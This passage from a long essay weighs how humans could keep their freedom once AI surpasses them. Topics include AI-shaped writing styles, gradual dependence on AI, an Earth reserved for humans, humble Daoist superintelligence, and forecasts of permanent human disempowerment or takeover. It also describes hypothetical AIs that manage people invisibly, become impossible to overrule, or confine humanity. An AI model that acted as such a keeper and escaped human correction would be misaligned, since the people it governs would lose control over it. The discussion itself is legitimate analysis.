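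Zhou thinks that something like domestication has begun in people's writing. He notices Claude's style in conference slides, YouTube videos and articles by well-known experts, and calls this "Claudyceps", after *Cordyceps*, a kind of fungus that takes over insects' bodies. His own style is still so distinctive that a Claude model can often identify him from ten or twelve messages. We can't tell from one reader's impressions how far other people's thinking has changed. Television and newspapers also made people sound more alike. But a public that gets its arguments from the same few AI systems would find it harder to notice when those systems were wrong.

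Pettit's account fits this route less well, because in the early stages it isn't clear who the master is. A hospital that depends on an AI system to choose treatments is mostly at the mercy of the company that sells the system. The AI would become the master only when neither the hospital nor the company could overrule it or do without it. That might happen years before anyone noticed, especially if the system always behaved well.

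Jones's route is also harder to refuse than Alexander's. Zhou can say that he does not consent to a handover, but he has no similar occasion to object when his bank, his doctor and his town council each start taking an AI's advice. People can ask of each new use whether they could still reverse it without losing more than they would accept. Airlines already do something like this when they encourage pilots to occasionally hand-fly parts of a flight normally left to the autopilot. A country that wanted to be able to stop using its machines would need judges, farmers and doctors who still worked without them, and it would have to accept some mistakes that the machines would have avoided.

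## An Earth reserved for humans

Some writers imagine a reserve as large as the Earth or the Solar System, where far more powerful AIs leave humans to run their own affairs. People could keep their own judges, farmers and doctors more easily if the AIs stayed away.

### A promise made in advance

*Sanctuary for Humans*, an essay on an online forum, starts from the hopeful assumption that people have made AI safe and can decide what will fill the universe. The two main possibilities it considers are a future like *Star Trek*, full of biological humans much like today's, and a very strange one, with digital people, for example, or matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. The strange future might be better, because if a simulated life is worth as much as a physical one and uses far fewer resources, the universe could hold thousands or millions of times as many good lives.

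The author doubts that people could fairly judge whether something else should replace them, because "it's hard to reason with a gun pointed at your head." They would also distrust anyone who argued for a future without humans, since some powerful people might want one for no good reason. The author therefore proposes that people first promise everyone now alive a permanent home, by walling off the Earth or the Solar System "for humans and humans only", and only then decide about the rest of the universe. The universe might contain a septillion star systems (1 followed by 24 zeros), so giving one to humans would sacrifice almost nothing even if it turned out to be a mistake.

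Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom make a similar argument about resources in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. They compare three ways of dividing resources: all to humans, all to digital minds that get much more well-being from the same resources, or 99.99 per cent to the digital minds and 0.01 per cent to humans. Someone who wanted the greatest total well-being would find the last division almost perfect. Ordinary humans might find it more than 90 per cent as good as having everything, because there would be so much to share. If there are a septillion star systems, 0.01 per cent of them is 100 billion billion, so a sanctuary of one star system is a very modest minimum.

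Promising humans safety in the Solar System would probably make them fairer when deciding what happens to the rest of the universe, but it might also make them careless. Workers who have to advise on closing their factory will judge the question more fairly if the company has already guaranteed them other jobs. But they may also take less care over it, because a mistake will no longer hurt them.

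The promise would also have to last after other minds became far more powerful than humans. The United States promised the Black Hills to the Sioux in an 1868 treaty, but took the land in 1877 after prospectors found gold there. Shulman and Bostrom think finding a division that suits both sides is easier than preventing one side from violating the other's interests later. They suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to keep the agreement, though they admit that designing minds to consent may be wrong. They compare humans to minorities that societies protect at some expense, including the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family. The rhino example is not encouraging, since poachers in South Africa still kill hundreds in a typical year.

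In the comments on *Sanctuary for Humans*, one reader pointed out that a sanctuary guarantees humanity's survival but not its control of the future. This reader wanted every person to have a say over their own share of the universe. Another replied that most people have no idea what to do with a galaxy. If its owner believed that stars were fake, what happened there would depend more on the design of the controls than on the owner's wishes. Shares would also let 0.1 per cent of people do something that 95 per cent strongly opposed, such as torturing copies of a controversial politician.

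The first reader answered that general laws could forbid such things, and that people would have plenty of time to become wiser before deciding. That is reasonable, but somebody would have to write the laws and judge who was wise enough, and they would then hold much of the control that the reader wanted everyone to have.

### Humans as wildlife

A sanctuary would be safer if the minds outside it were reluctant to interfere. In *Humble Superintelligence*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) suggests that engineers could design a superintelligence to be humble, cautious and "multilateral". A humble AI would accept that people who disagreed with it might be right, as a good professor of Kant's philosophy accepts that a first-year student may have understood a passage better than the professor has. A cautious AI would take small steps and wait to see how others reacted. A multilateral AI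 would seek the approval of humans and other AIs before acting, and would not manipulate them to get it.

He offers philosophical Daoism as one precedent. On his reading, the ancient Daoists valued the patterns of the world, including life and death, for their own sake. A Daoist superintelligence might see humans "much as a nature lover views wild animals". It would let nature take its "sometimes painful course" and would not interfere for its own benefit or for what it thought was the humans' benefit.

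A reader called Jared Harris welcomed the humility as a social virtue, because it means taking other people's ideas seriously, but he thought the Daoism could go wrong in two ways. The AI might start "preserving natural beauty" even when the humans it was preserving disagreed. Or it might guide them invisibly, like the leader in the Daoist saying whose people believe they did everything themselves. Tegmark's protector god rules in much this way. Schwitzgebel replied that he was "inclined to agree" with both the praise and the objection. A later comment, apparently also from Harris, called the Daoist path dangerous because it would give an AI "essentially unlimited license to experiment or 'manage' us".

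That is unfair to the nature lover Schwitzgebel describes, who does neither, but it is true of many real nature lovers. Yellowstone National Park's managers had killed off its wolves by the 1920s, and their successors brought wolves back in 1995. Both groups were looking after nature as they thought it should be. So an AI that loved humans in their natural state might resist change, just as a keeper that wanted a historical record would.

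The same attitude could also lead a keeper to do too little. In *On green*, Carlsmith uses "green" to mean a respect for the world as it is. He thinks AI researchers may be missing something valuable in it, but also takes its critics seriously. He quotes a story by Yudkowsky in which a character complains that wizards talk of nature's balance only when they "don't want to bother" helping people who are starving or sick. A superintelligence that could cure cancer but preferred to admire how people faced it would deserve the same complaint.

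People have a good reason to limit how much they intervene in the lives of wild animals. In *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns*, Donaldson and Kymlicka (2013) argue that wild animals should have sovereignty over the places where they live, but accept occasional human help, such as stopping a plague that threatens an entire ecosystem. Protecting all wild animals from predators and hunger, however, would turn nature into a zoo, because people would have to give each species its own enclosure and food supply and control how it moved and bred.

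This reason doesn't apply to human medicine. As Kymlicka says in GBS Schweiz's *Will Kymlicka on Animal Denizens and Foreigners in the Wilderness*, a welfare state can protect people from disease and hunger without drastically reducing their freedom. People can also say whether they want a treatment, and an AI with the social humility Harris admired would ask them. It would not have to choose between managing people and watching them suffer.

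Such an AI may be difficult to build. Researchers have long tried to define a powerful machine that limits its own effect on the world, and Carlsmith reports that Yudkowsky has more or less given up on the idea.

### Survival on a small share

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, another forum essay, predicts that something like a reserve will come about without anyone proposing it. It argues that if companies soon build AI that can develop technology without human help, humanity will probably survive but lose nearly everything outside a small allotment.

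Like Christiano, the author thinks that slight concern for people could be enough to save them. Most humans would not want a civilisation of intelligent octopuses to die out if saving it were safe and took almost no resources, and AIs might feel the same about humans. Humans treat farm animals badly because they want meat and eggs, but a mature superintelligence would have no use for people and so no such reason to mistreat them. The author therefore expects life on the allotment to be about as good as its resources allow.

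Humanity would lose its room to grow. No human could ever become as capable as the strongest AIs, because that would take more matter than people had. In the very distant future, when stars and other sources of energy run out, people with a small share would have to live shorter lives or become fewer. The author guesses that there is perhaps a 2 per cent chance that humanity gets a large part of the universe, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 1 per cent chance of a future that badly distorts what people want, which leaves about 77 per cent for permanent disempowerment. These guesses depend on AIs caring enough to keep humans at all. A commenter called the balance very fragile, because slightly less concern would mean extinction and slightly more would give people a real share of power.

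"Survival" might also mean less than people hope. In the comments, the author suggests that a stingy superintelligence could let everyone die and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. The author accepts that this would kill the people now alive, but says it would preserve "the future of humanity". Alternatively, people might survive only as digital minds, without direct access to the physical world, so that they could do no harm. One commenter complained that "we don't get to choose what existence means". The sanctuary proposal is much better in this respect, because its promise is to particular living people.

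The author thinks humanity could avoid all this by waiting. About four billion galaxies are within reach, and the expansion of the universe carries one out of reach every few years. A pause of a thousand years would therefore lose a few hundred galaxies, less than a ten-millionth of the total, while handing the universe to AIs would lose nearly all of it. The pause would do more serious harm to people alive now who might have lived much longer with AI's help. The author replies that they could have their bodies frozen in the hope of being revived later, but this offers little comfort because nobody has ever revived a frozen person.

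### Free inside the limits, or with a say over them

The people in the sanctuary might live exactly as they would if AIs had taken the rest of the universe and left them one star system, though humans would have set the sanctuary's boundary themselves.

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin (1959) separates the question "How far does government interfere with me?" from the question "Who governs me?" Suppose two towns ban cars from their centres. The residents of one voted for the ban and can repeal it, while a governor imposed it on the other. Drivers in both towns are equally free to drive, but only those in the first have a say over the ban. If the governor allowed cars on Sundays, people in the second town would have more freedom to drive but still no say. Berlin accepts that a "liberal-minded despot" could leave people a great deal of personal freedom, because liberty in the negative sense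 is concerned with "the area of control, not with its source". He thinks the wish to govern oneself is different from the wish to be free from interference, and may be just as deep.

*Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* argues that superintelligence need not take people's decisions away from them. The laws of physics carry out everything a person does, yet the person still decides. A superintelligence could support human life in a similar way, as long as it did not rewrite people's minds or manipulate them. This is a good reply to the view that humans could decide nothing in a world run by AI.

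A boundary set by an AI might still be harmful. Berlin defines coercion as deliberate interference by other people, so a guard who closes a road coerces travellers in a way that a mountain blocking it doesn't. He quotes Rousseau's remark that the nature of things does not madden us and "only ill will does". An AI's boundary would be more like the guard than the mountain, because the AI could have put it somewhere else, and people could reasonably ask why it hadn't.

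*The Solved World*, another online essay, raises the stronger objection that if an AI decides which parts of life to leave to humans, those parts are enclosures, however large and comfortable. But people often live under arrangements that others designed. Nobody alive today wrote the United States Constitution, and it does not make Americans captives, partly because they can amend it. A reserve would be an enclosure if its inhabitants had no way to change its terms. Giving them a say over its limits would also partly answer Pettit's objection to having a master.

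### A reserve of a billion people

Suppose a billion people, about as many as lived in 1800, have the Earth to themselves. The keeper's machines stay beyond the Moon. The people govern themselves in as many countries as they like, but they have no power over the boundary, and the keeper denies them any technology that might threaten it.

The nearest human equivalent to such a reserve is a protectorate, which runs its internal affairs while a stronger state handles its defence and foreign relations. In *Wild Animal Protectorates*, Hooley (2022) proposes a similar status for wild animals. He thinks that calling them sovereign obscures how much human states must do to stop their own citizens from harming them. An AI keeper would likewise have to restrain other AIs. It would also have to avoid harming the reserve from outside, for example by building so many machines around the Sun that they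 darken the Earth.

| Freedom | On the reserve |
|---|---|
| To speak, worship, marry and choose one's work | Remains, subject to the inhabitants' own laws |
| To elect and dismiss governments | Remains |
| To travel | Remains on Earth and ends at the boundary |
| To do research and build machines | Remains up to the keeper's limit |
| To change the boundary or the limit on technology | Gone |
| To resist the keeper by force | Gone |

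Most people would notice little difference from day to day. Fewer than a thousand people have ever been to space, and hardly anyone takes part in deciding how their country defends itself.

The limit on technology would intrude much more than the boundary. It would plainly cover advanced AI and large rockets. But the chips that run dangerous AI can also run hospital scanners and weather forecasts, and almost any science might eventually threaten the keeper. To enforce the limit, the keeper would have to inspect factories and laboratories, and perhaps censor textbooks, so the inhabitants would not fully govern themselves. Many countries accept inspections of their nuclear material under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they chose to join and can withdraw at three months' notice. People on the reserve would have no choice about joining and no way to withdraw. They would be much freer under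 a short published list of banned machines than under a keeper that judged each invention as it appeared.

**Expansion.** A billion people would have plenty of room at first, but steady growth would eventually fill a reserve of any size. If their energy use grew by 1 per cent a year, they would go from using all the sunlight that reaches the Earth to using the Sun's entire output in a little over 2,100 years. After that they would have to stop growing, though they could choose how.

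Donaldson and Kymlicka ask humans to accept a similar limit. They want people to stop spreading into wild animals' territory and live better on the land they already use. So humans could hardly call every limit on their growth unjust. But that limit protects animals already living there, and most of the Solar System is empty as far as anyone knows. The keeper would need another reason, such as its own safety, to confine people to the Earth.

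Safety would be a poor reason to stop individuals from leaving Earth. A woman who wanted to see Saturn's rings or live among the AIs would be no danger to them if she travelled as a passenger and carried no banned technology. They might reasonably search her luggage for such technology when she came home.

Cochrane thinks that humans and animals should be free to move anywhere on Earth, and that no group may claim exclusive territory. Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that such a right would be a disaster for wild animals because it would let people into their habitats. A hogfish in Belize needs its reef but not the rest of the world. Humans on the reserve would need the Earth in much the same way, and a universal right to roam would let AIs in. Unlike the hogfish, many humans would also want to travel, so a fair keeper would let them leave while keeping AIs out. This arrangement favours humans,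 but it is fair because they would be by far the weaker side.

**Enhancement.** The keeper could safely allow people to cure inherited diseases. It would have more reason to worry if they improved their memory and intelligence, because sufficiently clever humans could threaten it. If it prevented those improvements, it would be part of the reason people couldn't effectively challenge its terms.

The inhabitants might also disagree about enhancing themselves. Those who made themselves ten times as intelligent could soon be running everything. If the reserve were for humans only, somebody would have to decide whether a person who had become a digital mind still belonged there. Letting people leave to enhance themselves would suit both sides, but only if the keeper accepted increasingly powerful former humans outside the boundary. Otherwise, the keeper would limit how far anyone could enhance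 themselves, on the reserve or off it.

Self-government doesn't guarantee liberty. As Berlin notes, a democracy may take away freedoms that a tolerant despot would have left alone. Some governments on the reserve might persecute minorities or keep women at home. Even without persecution, about 50,000 of the billion inhabitants would be murdered each year at today's global rate. A keeper that could see everything could probably prevent most of those murders.

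Donaldson and Kymlicka discuss a similar case. Some countries in Latin America and Africa have murder rates almost 100 times those of some in East Asia, yet nobody would let Japan take over Honduras to make it safer. Powerful states could use safety as an excuse for conquest, and Hondurans also have an interest in leading their own way of life. The international community therefore reserves intervention for extreme abuses such as genocide. One reason to set the bar for intervention somewhat lower for the keeper is that it could intervene more easily than Japan, perhaps without hurting anyone. But nobody could stop it from using safety as an excuse, which is a reason to keep the bar high.

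The keeper could do a good deal without taking over. It could announce in advance that it would stop mass killing and slavery, and offer a home outside to anyone who fled. This would help a dissident who could reach the boundary, but not a prisoner or a small child. They would need someone to come in for them, and their own government would be very unlikely to request that. The European Court of Human Rights deals with a similar problem by hearing complaints from individuals against their own governments. If prisoners on the reserve could appeal to the keeper in this way, the keeper would become a judge of how humans governed themselves. The inhabitants could protect their self-government by refusing to allow such appeals, but that would leave prisoners without this protection.
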